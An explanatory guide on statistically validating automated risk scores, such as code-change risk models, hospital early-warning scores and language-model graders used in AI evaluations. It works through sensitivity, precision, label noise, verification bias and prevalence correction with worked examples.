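# How to validate automated risk scores that check human judgement or gate AI releases

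## What a risk score claims, and the terms needed to test it

An automated risk score is a number that software gives an item to estimate how likely the item is to be defective, or how bad the defect would be. The item may be a change to a program, a hospital patient's chart, a conversation with a chatbot or a whole AI model awaiting release. In response to a high score, a software company may hold back a code change, a hospital may send a doctor to the bedside, and an AI developer may delay a model. Validating a score means finding out whether high scores go with defects, and whether people decide better with the score than without it.

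A score is separate from a flag. The tool gives each item a score, somebody picks a threshold, and the tool flags every item whose score passes it.

### From an item to a score

The simplest scores come from rules that a person could apply by hand. British hospitals use the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) to spot patients who are getting worse. Staff record breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature, and each reading earns more points the further it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The score is the total, and 5 or more calls for an urgent review, while 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment. A patient with new confusion (3 points) who also needs oxygen (2 points) therefore reaches the urgent threshold even if every other reading is normal. Any single reading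 that earns 3 points also prompts an urgent review, so the confusion alone would be enough.

A statistical model replaces the hand-set points with weights that it learns from past cases. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe one at Meta that predicts whether a code change will cause a severe fault for users. It uses about a dozen kinds of fact about the change, such as how many files it touches, whether one of those files had a part in an earlier severe fault, and how many changes the author has made before. Each fact x gets a weight w, and a standard formula, logistic regression, squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

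score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

A language model can do the same job on the raw text of the change, without anybody choosing the facts. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, instruct a model to say whether a change could cause an outage by answering with a single token, 0 or 1. They then convert the model's logits (the numbers it computes for the two possible tokens) into one score from 0 to 1, instead of using the answer itself. If the logits are a for "0" and b for "1", the usual conversion is e^b / (e^a + e^b).

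Abreu and colleagues considered asking the model directly for a risk number but thought this unreliable, because the model has no fixed scale of risk to apply from one change to the next. Graders, which are language models that people use to score or label another system's output, often give a number directly anyway. In *Bloom*, an evaluation tool from the AI company Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a grader rates each transcript of a test conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed some behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. A transcript rated 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour.

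Real systems often mix these methods. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a system at Amazon Prime Video in which a language model extracts features from a code change and a separate model uses them to assess risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that puts most machine-written changes through fixed rules, then a statistical risk score, then a language-model reviewer. The reviewer must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that the change is safe, so at that step a low number, rather than a high one, signals risk.

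A risk score may be a probability or only a ranking, however the tool computes it. A score of 0.3 might mean that 30 in 100 such items are defective, but often it means only that the item ranks as riskier than one with a score of 0.2. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on data resampled so that one change in six was faulty, whereas roughly one in 500 was faulty in Meta's real traffic. Scores from a model trained this way will be far too high as probabilities unless someone corrects them. They can still rank changes well from safe to risky, and Meta needed only a ranking because its policy was to hold back the riskiest 5, 10 or 50% of changes, depending on the season.

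That policy also sets its thresholds by rank. Adams and colleagues let a change from a trusted automated source skip human review if it falls in the safest 50%, while other AI-written changes must fall in the safest 20% and human-written ones, by default, in the safest 5%. The hospital score has a fixed cut-off, so the number of flags rises when more patients are very ill. But if a tool ranks each week's changes against one another and flags the riskier half, it will flag half of them every week, regardless of how many contain bugs.

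### Four uses of one score

Adams and colleagues count about 20 features that use Meta's risk score. *DRS-OSS* (2025), a similar open-source tool, also offers its score for choosing which tests to run, blocking changes and routing them to reviewers. Most such applications fall into four categories of use, which need different evidence.

One use of a risk score is to block an item. In the system that Abreu and colleagues describe, a change that scores above the threshold cannot go into the code base during a freeze. Its author can revise it, wait for the freeze to end, or ask managers for an exception. A false alarm delays a harmless change, and a miss may lead to an outage.

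A score can also serve as a second opinion on a person's decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software of this type for medical images. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) describes the software as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. The regulation, which the legal publisher FindLaw reprints, specifies that the software does not replace the radiologist's own review and is not for triage. The joint result of person and tool is what matters here, because a tool that finds only what the radiologist would have found anyway adds nothing, however good it is alone.

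Triage, or putting a queue in order, has its own regulation. FDA's *Product Classification* covers software that moves urgent scans up a specialist's list but provides no other information. The specialist still works through the list, so the benefit is that urgent scans are read sooner. The rule's text, in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, therefore requires makers to show that the algorithm is accurate and that triage is effective, for example through a shorter wait for prioritised images.

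The remaining use is to estimate how common a defect is, and here no individual item matters. Gupta and colleagues compare 16 AI models by "elicitation rate", the share of test transcripts that the grader rates 7 or higher. The grader's rating is the score for each transcript, and 7 is the threshold. The elicitation rate is then the score for the model as a whole, and a developer could set a threshold on that too. Errors in the transcript ratings carry over into the model's score.

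### The running example

Suppose a team makes 10,000 code changes, of which 100 are defective. An automated tool flags 575 changes, of which 80 are defective and 495 are sound. Of the 9,425 changes it doesn't flag, 20 are defective and 9,405 are sound.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

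Nobody who runs a real tool has this full table. The 20 misses are among the 9,425 changes that the tool passed, and usually no one rechecks those. The example assumes complete knowledge so that the terms have exact values.

- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are defective, before anyone looks at a score: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of defective items that the tool flags: 80 / 100 = 80%. Many papers call it recall. The other 20% are misses, or false negatives.
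- **Specificity** is the share of sound items that the tool leaves alone: 9,405 / 9,900 = 95%. The other 5% are false alarms, or false positives.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are defective: 80 / 575 = 13.9%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- The **flag rate** is the share of all items that the tool flags, rightly or wrongly: 575 / 10,000 = 5.75%.

Sensitivity and precision have the same numerator, the 80 defects caught, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of defects that the tool flagged, while precision is the share of flags that were right. This tool catches four in five defects, but about six in seven of its flags are wrong. Precision also changes with the base rate, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, while sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable properties of a test.

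The tool looks useful for ordering a review queue, because reviewers who start with the flagged changes reach 80 of the 100 defects after reading under 6% of the changes. But its flag rate is a badly inaccurate estimate of how common defects are, at 5.75% when the true rate is 1%. The excess comes from false alarms. The tool flags 80% of the 1% of changes that are defective, which adds 0.8 points to the flag rate, and 5% of the 99% that are sound, which adds 4.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw share of positive verdicts from any imperfect grader is biased in this way, except in the rare case where the two kinds of error cancel. Their correction uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity to remove the bias, and here it gives exactly 1%.

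### Two figures that mislead

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the measure most people use. The tool is right about 80 defective changes and 9,405 sound ones, so its accuracy is 94.9%. A team that had no tool and flagged nothing would catch no defects, but it would be right about all 9,900 sound changes and have an accuracy of 99%.

An early example of this trap dates from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts. His forecasts were 96.6% correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley had real skill, having predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes with 72 false alarms. Accuracy hid this skill because 2,680 of the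 forecasts were correct predictions of no tornado.

The flag rate is also misleading. A lottery that flags 5.75% of changes at random would raise the same number of flags, 575, and keep reviewers just as busy. But on average it would catch only 5.75% of the defects, or about 6 of the 100, while the real tool catches 80. A vendor's report that a tool "flagged 575 risky changes" could describe either one, so it is no evidence of validity.

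Abreu and colleagues used random selection as their baseline: holding back a random X% of changes catches X% of the severe faults on average. They then compared six models on about 181,000 later changes, 305 of which had caused severe faults. Each model flagged the 10% of changes it scored as riskiest, and all six caught more than the 10% of faults expected from random selection. The weakest caught 18.0%, the logistic regression already in use caught 27.9%, and the best, a language model they had fine-tuned on past changes, caught 42.3%.

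Gilbert's own remedy was to subtract the hits expected by chance. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 occurred, so random forecasting would have given 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 2 hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from Finley's hits and from the total number of tornadoes forecast or observed, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.216. A few months later the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, sensitivity minus the share of sound cases that raise a false alarm, and got 0.523. Both measures give zero to a forecaster who never forecasts a tornado, and zero on average to one who guesses. But they can disagree about which of two tools is better. The code-review tool in the running example gets 0.126 on Gilbert's measure, worse than Finley, and 0.75 on Peirce's, better than Finley. The tool raises about six false alarms for every defect it catches, which greatly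 lowers its score on Gilbert's measure. Peirce's measure divides those false alarms by the thousands of sound changes, so they barely affect the score. It is safer to ask for the four counts in the table than for any single index.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and *Externally validated models for first diagnosis and risk of progression* notes that 0.5 amounts to guessing. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates that curves of different shapes can have the same area, so a team cannot work out from the area alone how many defects it will miss at its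 chosen threshold.

### What a validation has to answer

Testing whether the score finds the defects means filling in the table for a real tool, including the cell for defects that the score missed and nobody has inspected. It also requires a definition of "defective" that does not depend on the score.

A tool could reach 80% sensitivity without responding to the defects themselves, by flagging any change to a file with a history of defects. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a change that only adds comments, which cannot cause a fault. Their regression model might still flag it because an earlier faulty change touched the same file. A score like that may do well for years and then fail when bugs start appearing in other files.

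Testing whether a risk score improves decisions requires comparing what people decide with it to what they would have decided without it. Differences in incident rates can have other causes. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by Meta's automated pipeline cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but the pipeline admits only changes that meet conservative safety criteria, so some gap would appear even if its review step caught nothing.

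## Deciding what counts as a defect and who labels it

The table in the running example has one column for "defective" changes and one for "sound" changes. A team has to sort real changes into these columns without using the score, and the team's verdict on each change is the reference label. Sensitivity, specificity and precision all compare the tool with these labels, so mistakes in the labels distort the figures.

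The team first writes down what counts as a defect, before anyone sees a score. It then chooses whether the verdicts will come from records of harm, expert judgement or both. The labellers work without seeing the score and treat flagged and unflagged items alike. Two or more people label at least some of the items independently, and the team keeps both verdicts when they differ.

### Writing the definition first

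A usable definition of a defect specifies the harm and how severe it must be. For code, the definition might be "a change is defective if it can make users lose data or service in normal use", which excludes code that is merely ugly.

Suppose the team skips this step. A reviewer opens a flagged change, finds no bug, but notices some confusing variable names and counts them as a defect. Nobody checks the 9,425 unflagged changes for confusing names. The tool's measured precision and sensitivity both rise, even though the tool hasn't improved.

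The team should also fix the threshold in advance. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns and notes that in 16 of them, researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, which makes other studies less likely to get the same result.

Defects are harder to define in conversations than in code. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers who test how chatbots affect users, asks researchers to state precisely what passes and what fails, and to get clinical experts' help with borderline cases. It notes that a reply can fail either by harming the user or by refusing something it should have answered. It also suggests splitting a broad harm into several narrower questions, each judged pass or fail separately.

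### Recorded harm and expert judgement

Some labels record the harm that people ultimately care about, such as an outage, an infection or a complaint. Meta's records of severe faults are one example. But a defective change leaves no record if nobody runs the faulty code, or if engineers blame the outage on something else. Records also take time to build up, and people who act on a flag may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

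Even hospital records can miss diagnoses or include unconfirmed ones. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* checked hospital records of gestational diabetes against a separate validated set of diagnoses. The hospital records lacked 564 of the 3,952 validated cases (about 14%). They also included 771 cases that the validated set did not confirm (18.5% of all recorded cases).

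Experts can find a defect before it hurts anyone, and they can do it this week. What they miss is whatever the material in front of them doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* works through this for dental AI, where human readers label flat X-rays for disease at the root of a tooth and some diseased teeth look healthy on the image. It gives a formula for the tool's sensitivity to the disease itself:

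true sensitivity = (sensitivity against labels × readers' sensitivity) + (false-alarm rate against labels × share of disease the readers miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity against the readers' labels, and that the readers find 60% of diseased teeth. The formula gives 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.56, so the tool would find 56% of diseased teeth, not the reported 90%. This assumes that the tool flags the diseased teeth the readers missed only as often as it flags teeth they correctly called healthy. The true figure would be lower if the tool tends to miss the same teeth as the readers and higher if it tends to catch the ones they miss, but the readers' labels alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

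Both sources can also be wrong about some groups more than others. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, warns that if doctors underdiagnose a group, a tool that repeats their bias can look more accurate for that group than one that detects the disease they missed.

It is best to test the tool against both expert labels and outages, and to report the results separately. If the tool does well against expert labels and badly against outages, the experts and the tool may be responding to the same harmless signs. Averaging the results would hide that. A team can also plant defects itself, so that it already knows the correct labels for those items.

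### Counting only the right catch

A tool can flag a defective change for the wrong reason. Suppose it points to a slow but harmless loop, while the real defect is a missing permission check forty lines further down. Scoring each change as a whole counts this as a catch, because the change was defective and the tool flagged it. But a reviewer who follows the flag will look at the loop, see that it is fine and may well approve the change.

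This happens with medical images too. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a systematic review of AI that reads mammograms, includes a study of where one tool put its marks. That study found 18 location errors, eight of which turned out to be benign lesions.

So the label should record what the defect is and where it is, and a flag should count as a catch only if it points there. The team decides beforehand how close the flag must be, such as within the same function or the same paragraph of a conversation. If 20 of the 80 catches in the running example point at something else, sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. This check doesn't apply to a tool that gives only a number, so the team should claim only that the tool flags changes to look at.

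### Keeping the score out of the label

Labellers who know the score examine flagged items more closely. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias and cites a study comparing Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. The study did not report that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results, so those results may have influenced their readings.

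The effect can be large even if every labeller is honest. In the running example, suppose labellers study each flagged change for an hour and find all 80 defects there, but skim the unflagged changes and find only 5 of the 20. The tool then appears to have caught 80 of 85 defects, a sensitivity of 94%. If they label only the flagged changes, it appears to have caught 80 of 80, a sensitivity of 100%.

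Incorporation bias is more direct because the score helps to form the label. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* explains it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers need surgery. The outcome is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when they decided, so some of the agreement between the X-ray and the outcome comes from the X-ray's influence on that decision. The three police studies that the paper criticises have the same flaw because the roadside sobriety test is both the test being evaluated and the standard for whether a driver was impaired.

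The bias is common. In 10 of the 18 studies in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, the diagnosis used as the standard depended partly on a rival blood test in the same comparison. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people reading one result knew the other.

The labels used to test an automated score can also depend on the score itself or on a related model. If engineers roll back a change because the tool flagged it, and the team then counts every rollback as a defect, the tool's flags have influenced its own reference labels. The same problem arises when a language model labels the conversations used to test a grader built on that model. Anthropic lists models grading themselves or related models among the common faults of evaluations.

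To prevent all this, someone outside the labelling group removes the score and the tool's comments from each item, then shuffles flagged and unflagged items together. Labellers get the same instructions and the same amount of time for each item. People who handled a flag when it was first raised already know the answer, so they shouldn't label that item.

### What a 2% label error does

Careful, blinded labellers still make mistakes, and when defects are rare, even a small error rate can make most "defective" labels wrong. Suppose labellers are wrong 2% of the time in each direction on the 10,000 changes with 100 defects. They correctly label 98 of the defects, but they also label 198 of the 9,900 sound changes as defective. About two thirds of the 296 changes labelled defective are therefore sound.

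A perfect tool would flag the 100 real defects and nothing else. Its sensitivity would appear to be 33%, because it would flag only 98 of the 296 changes labelled as defects. The table compares it with a tool that copies the labels, including their mistakes, and with the tool from the running example, whose mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to the labellers'.

| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True precision | Apparent precision |
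|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect tool | 100% | 33% | 100% | 98% |
| Running example | 80% | 30% | 14% | 15% |
| Copy of the labels | 98% | 100% | 33% | 100% |

By these figures, the perfect tool and the running example look almost equally poor at finding defects, while the copy looks flawless even though two in three of its flags are false alarms. A team that chose a tool this way would reject the perfect one.

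Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, studied the same problem in radiology, where hospitals use language models to turn written reports into labels for testing imaging AI. They simulated 10,000 cases and varied the labelling model's sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had perfect sensitivity but only 90% specificity, a perfect imaging tool appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. (The abstract gives the specificity for this result as 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which matches the arithmetic. A specificity of 95% would produce an apparent sensitivity of 69%.) When 90% of patients had the disease, the labels' missed cases instead lowered the tool's apparent specificity.

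They also ran 5,000 random trials per setting for a tool whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. At a base rate of 10%, every trial underestimated the tool's sensitivity once the labels' specificity fell below 95%. A larger test set wouldn't fix this, because the error is a bias that doesn't average out.

As a rule of thumb, a perfect tool appears to miss about half the defects when the labellers' false-alarm rate equals the base rate of defects. A 2% error rate is realistic. In the gestational diabetes study, hospital records wrongly listed 2.3% of healthy pregnancies as cases. About one pregnancy in ten was a true case, so a perfect predictor would have appeared to catch 81% of cases. If only one in a hundred had been a true case, it would have appeared to catch less than a third.

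Imperfect labels and rare classes also affect indices that combine the counts of true and false positives and negatives. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* examined the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0 for guessing. With imperfect labels and a very rare class, the coefficient was near zero for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity were both 80%.

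The remedy that takes the least work is for a second labeller to check every change the first labellers called defective, whether or not the tool flagged it. That means checking 296 changes instead of 10,000. If the second labeller also errs 2% of the time, and independently, about 96 real defects and 4 sound changes will keep the defect label. The perfect tool then appears to have 96% sensitivity. This result depends on independent errors, because a second labeller who is misled by the same things as the first will confirm the same mistakes.

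Rechecking only the items where the tool and the label disagree is less safe. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* used this method on a set of 736,083 images from a national eye-screening programme. Ophthalmologists who couldn't see the earlier grades judged a random sample of the disagreements, and the researchers used the resulting error rates to correct the totals. Hiding the earlier grades was right, but this kind of correction can only move labels towards the tool, and it misses errors that the tool and the first graders share.

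### Measuring disagreement between labellers

A team can find out how noisy its labels are by having two people label the same items. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a medical student and a junior radiologist labelled the notes in stages, with no set that both had labelled, so the study could not measure how much they agreed.

The plain share of matching verdicts flatters labellers when defects are rare, much as accuracy flatters a tool. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance if each handed out labels at their usual rate:

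κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* compared a language model's labels with the consensus labels of radiologists. The labels matched on 94.2% of sentences, and kappa was 0.917. The two figures are close because the sentences fell into four fairly common categories, so chance alone would produce matches on only about 31% of sentences.

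The result is very different when defects are rare. Two labellers who each err 2% of the time on the 10,000 changes will agree on 96% of them. But each labels about 3% of the changes defective, so they would agree on 94% by chance, and kappa is only 0.32. Reporting only the 96% would hide the problem that made a perfect tool look useless.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Labelers can disagree without any of them making an error. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes. An item is ambiguous if it lacks the information needed to settle what it means. For example, "you'll regret this" may be a threat or a joke between friends. A task is vague if nobody has defined the cutoff, such as how rude a comment must be to count as toxic.

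Raters usually have to pick one answer, which is called forced choice. Suppose a person and a language model would both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment. If the person then picks "not toxic" and the model picks "toxic", the validation records a disagreement even though their ratings of the two labels would be the same.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes response sets instead, where each rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. The team then chooses a cut-off, for example that a comment counts as toxic if at least half the raters ticked "toxic". The paper proves that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices, where raters pick only one answer, because infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same votes. The exception is a task whose options don't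 overlap, for instance because it has a "maybe" option for items where both yes and no are reasonable.

The key quantity is β, the chance that a rater who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". One of the paper's cases uses 200 online comments, chosen because raters had disagreed about them. If β is zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agrees with the human raters on whether to suppress a comment in 61% of cases, and Mistral Small agrees in 6%. If β is 0.4, Sonnet's agreement falls to 42% and Mistral Small's rises to 100%. The human votes are identical for both values of β, so a team that picks the grader with the most matching votes will pick Sonnet whichever value is right.

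Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation picked graders that performed up to 31% worse than those their method picked. They measured performance on the grader's intended use, either filtering content or estimating how common a property is. The 31% figure depends on assumed values of β for the human raters, because the datasets held only forced choices from people. The researchers took these values from the range they had measured in language models, which was wide, from 0.1 to 0.53 for one task alone. The experiments show convincingly that forced-choice validation can rank graders wrongly, but they show less about how often this happens with real raters.

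Raters might tick every answer, which would tell the team nothing. Guerdan replies in the paper's code repository that forcing one answer only hides the uncertainty. The method takes fairly little extra rating to adopt, since about 100 items rated both ways are enough to estimate β for an existing forced-choice dataset. It needs separate answer options, so it doesn't directly cover a grader that scores from 1 to 100.

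### Harms with no agreed definition

A sceptic may object that all this assumes a correct answer exists. Whether a change caused an outage is a matter of fact, but whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative may not be, in which case "sensitivity to manipulation" has no meaning.

The objection is valid for single figures on the hardest items, but not for clear cases. Experts who disagree about where manipulation begins may still all agree that a reply is manipulative if it invents a deadline to make a user pay. A tool that misses such replies is a bad tool under any definition of manipulation. Expert agreement doesn't prove harm, though, because the experts may share a mistake that only later records would reveal.

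When some labels are disputed, a team can report sensitivity as a range. Suppose a panel agrees that 80 replies are manipulative and splits on another 40. The tool flags 68 of the 80, so its sensitivity on clear cases is 85%. It also flags 20 of the disputed 40. Its overall sensitivity is lowest if the 20 disputed replies it flagged are fine and the 20 it passed are manipulative, because it then catches 68 of 100 manipulative replies. If the reverse is true, it catches 88 of 100. Its sensitivity is therefore between 68% and 88%, however the panel settles the disputes.

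If the release rule requires 60%, the tool passes and the dispute can wait. If it requires 80%, whether the tool passes depends on what "manipulative" means, and more data from the same panel won't settle that. Someone has to define the term, and then the panel has to relabel the 40 replies, still without seeing the scores.

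## Estimating misses and the true defect rate from a sample

Labelling takes time, so most teams start with the flagged items. In the running example, they label 575 flagged changes and find 80 defects, which gives the tool a precision of 13.9%. They still don't know its sensitivity, because that also depends on how many defects are in the 9,425 changes nobody opened. The tool catches 80% of all defects if those changes contain 20 defects, but only 20% if they contain 320, and the 575 labels would be the same in both cases.

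### When few unflagged items get checked

Adding a few unflagged items to the labelled set and calculating sensitivity from the whole set still overstates sensitivity. Medical researchers call this error partial verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors check the diagnosis of all 170 patients who test positive but only 10% of the 830 who test negative. The checked patients include 80 ill people whom the test caught and 2 whom it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. Its specificity appears to be 47%, because most of the healthy people who tested negative were never checked. Precision is also 47%, which is correct because it depends only on the patients who tested positive, all of whom were checked.

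Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales up each group separately. The 2 ill patients among the 83 checked negatives imply 20 among all 830, which brings sensitivity back to 80 / 100.

The correction can greatly change a result. Alonzo applies it to a 2005 study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who had a heart ultrasound under stress to look for coronary artery disease. Doctors then used angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, to check 62.5% of the patients with positive results but only 6.9% of those with negative results. The ultrasound's sensitivity was 74.1% among the checked patients and 24.0% after the correction.

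The lower figure, 24%, may also be wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the method assumes only the test result decided who was checked. Of the 28 patients who had angiography despite a negative ultrasound, 15 had the disease. If doctors chose those 28 because they looked ill in other ways, the 379 unchecked patients were probably healthier, which would make 24% too low. Alonzo also describes a calculation that assumes nothing about the unchecked patients and tries every possibility. Here it gives a range of 10% to 83% for the sensitivity.

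A software team can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which unflagged changes to label. If it lets engineers pick the ones that look suspicious, it will have the same problem as the hospital.

### Searching for misses

Suppose the team labels all 575 flagged changes and a random 500 of the 9,425 unflagged ones, and finds 80 defects among the flagged changes and one among the 500. Each of the 500 represents 18.85 unflagged changes, so the estimated number of misses is about 19, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 19), or 81%.

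This is close to the truth, but partly by luck. When there are 20 misses, a random sample of 500 changes will include none of them about a third of the time, and the estimated sensitivity will be 100%. It will include two or more 29% of the time, and the estimate will be 68% or less. The 95% interval for the number of misses, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in at least 95% of samples, runs from about 0.5 to 105. The team has already found one miss, so the lower limit can be raised to 1, which gives a range for sensitivity of 43% to 99%. If the team labelled 2,000 unflagged changes and found four defects, the range would still be 62% to 94%.

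The team can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose 18 of the 20 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged changes with the highest scores, just below the threshold. The team labels 250 of those and 250 of the other 8,425. Each defect found in the first group then counts as 4 misses, because the team labelled one change in four, and each defect found in the second counts as 33.7 (8,425/250). If the team finds five defects in the first group and none in the second, it estimates 20 misses. Without the weights, five defects in 500 labels would give an estimate of 94. The typical error is about 11 misses, compared with about 19 for a simple random sample of 500.

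Alonzo calls this inverse probability weighting. It requires every unflagged change to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A team that never samples the lowest-scored changes can't detect the defects that the tool rated least risky. The gain also depends on most misses having scores near the threshold. A single defect in the second group would raise the estimate from 20 misses to 54.

If the sample contains no defects, there may still be misses, but the sample limits how many. If a share p of the unflagged changes is defective, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean items the team can be 95% confident that the defective share is below 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 500 changes the limit is 0.6%, or 57 misses, so sensitivity is at least 80 / 137, or 58%. To show a sensitivity of 90% this way, the team would need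 to check about 3,200 unflagged changes without finding a defect. The rule assumes a random sample of unrelated items and labellers who recognise every defect; if they overlook half, the limit doubles.

A second detector can also help estimate misses, as long as it works without seeing the first tool's flags. It could be another tool, a team of reviewers or a stream of user reports. Suppose it finds 50 confirmed defects across all 10,000 changes, and the first tool had flagged 40 of them. The first tool's sensitivity is then about 80%. Since the first tool caught 80 defects overall, there are about 100 in total. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 66% to 90%, much narrower than before, because it is based on 50 defects instead of one.

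The estimate is accurate only if the second detector is as likely to find the defects that the tool missed as the ones it caught. Usually it is less likely to find the missed ones, because some defects are easy for everyone to find. Suppose 60 of the 100 defects are easy and 40 are subtle, and the tool catches all the easy ones and half the subtle ones. The second detector finds 45 easy defects and 4 subtle ones, 2 of which the tool had flagged. The tool now appears to catch 47 of 49 defects, or 96%, when it really catches 80%. If the second detector specialises in what the tool misses, the estimate is too low instead.

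### Items from the same source

These intervals assume the labels are independent. But suppose the 500 unflagged changes come from 50 engineers, ten from each. An engineer who has misunderstood a library will probably repeat the mistake, and a careful one may make none in ten changes. The second change from an engineer therefore adds less information than the first.

The usual adjustment divides the number of items by

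1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two items from the same source. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two items and 1 if they are always the same. The formula comes from adding up variances. If one item has variance v, the total for m unrelated items has variance mv. When the items are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρv, and the sum is mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

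With ten changes per engineer and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 500 labels give about as much information as 179 independent ones. If all 500 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 158 misses instead of 57, and the lowest plausible sensitivity drops from 58% to 34%.

Tests of AI models are especially prone to this, because running the same prompt many times is easy. Twenty prompts run 25 times each produce 500 transcripts, but at ρ = 0.2 these give only as much information as 86 independent ones. More runs of the same 20 prompts can never raise that figure above 20 / 0.2 = 100, so writing more prompts is more useful. Nobody knows ρ in advance, and it is hard to estimate from a few defects, so a safe approach is to take one item from each of many sources.

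### Working back from the flag rate

The methods so far give the defect rate for one batch, about 1% (80 defects caught plus about 19 missed, out of 10,000). The team may want the rate for next month's batch without doing all the labelling again. If it knows the tool's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the defect rate from the flag rate. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to graders.

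The flag rate is the sum of defects caught and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%.

The estimated defect rate is very sensitive to specificity. If the team assumes a specificity of 96% instead of 95%, the same flag rate gives 0.0175 / 0.76, or 2.3%. If it assumes 94%, the estimate is negative. The denominator is Peirce's measure of a tool's skill, so a weaker tool has a smaller denominator, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator more.

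An honest report therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the tool's error rates. Lee and colleagues build one from the variance below. They define "correct" as the positive class, so the formula here swaps the classes to make defects positive. F is the flag rate among n items, and d is the estimated defect rate:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − d)² × spec(1 − spec)/(sound items labelled) + d² × sens(1 − sens)/(defective items labelled)] / (sens + spec − 1)²

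The three terms in square brackets account for uncertainty in the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The published interval also adds one correct and one wrong imaginary verdict to each labelled group, so that a small group with no errors doesn't look perfect. It also cuts off values below 0 or above 1.

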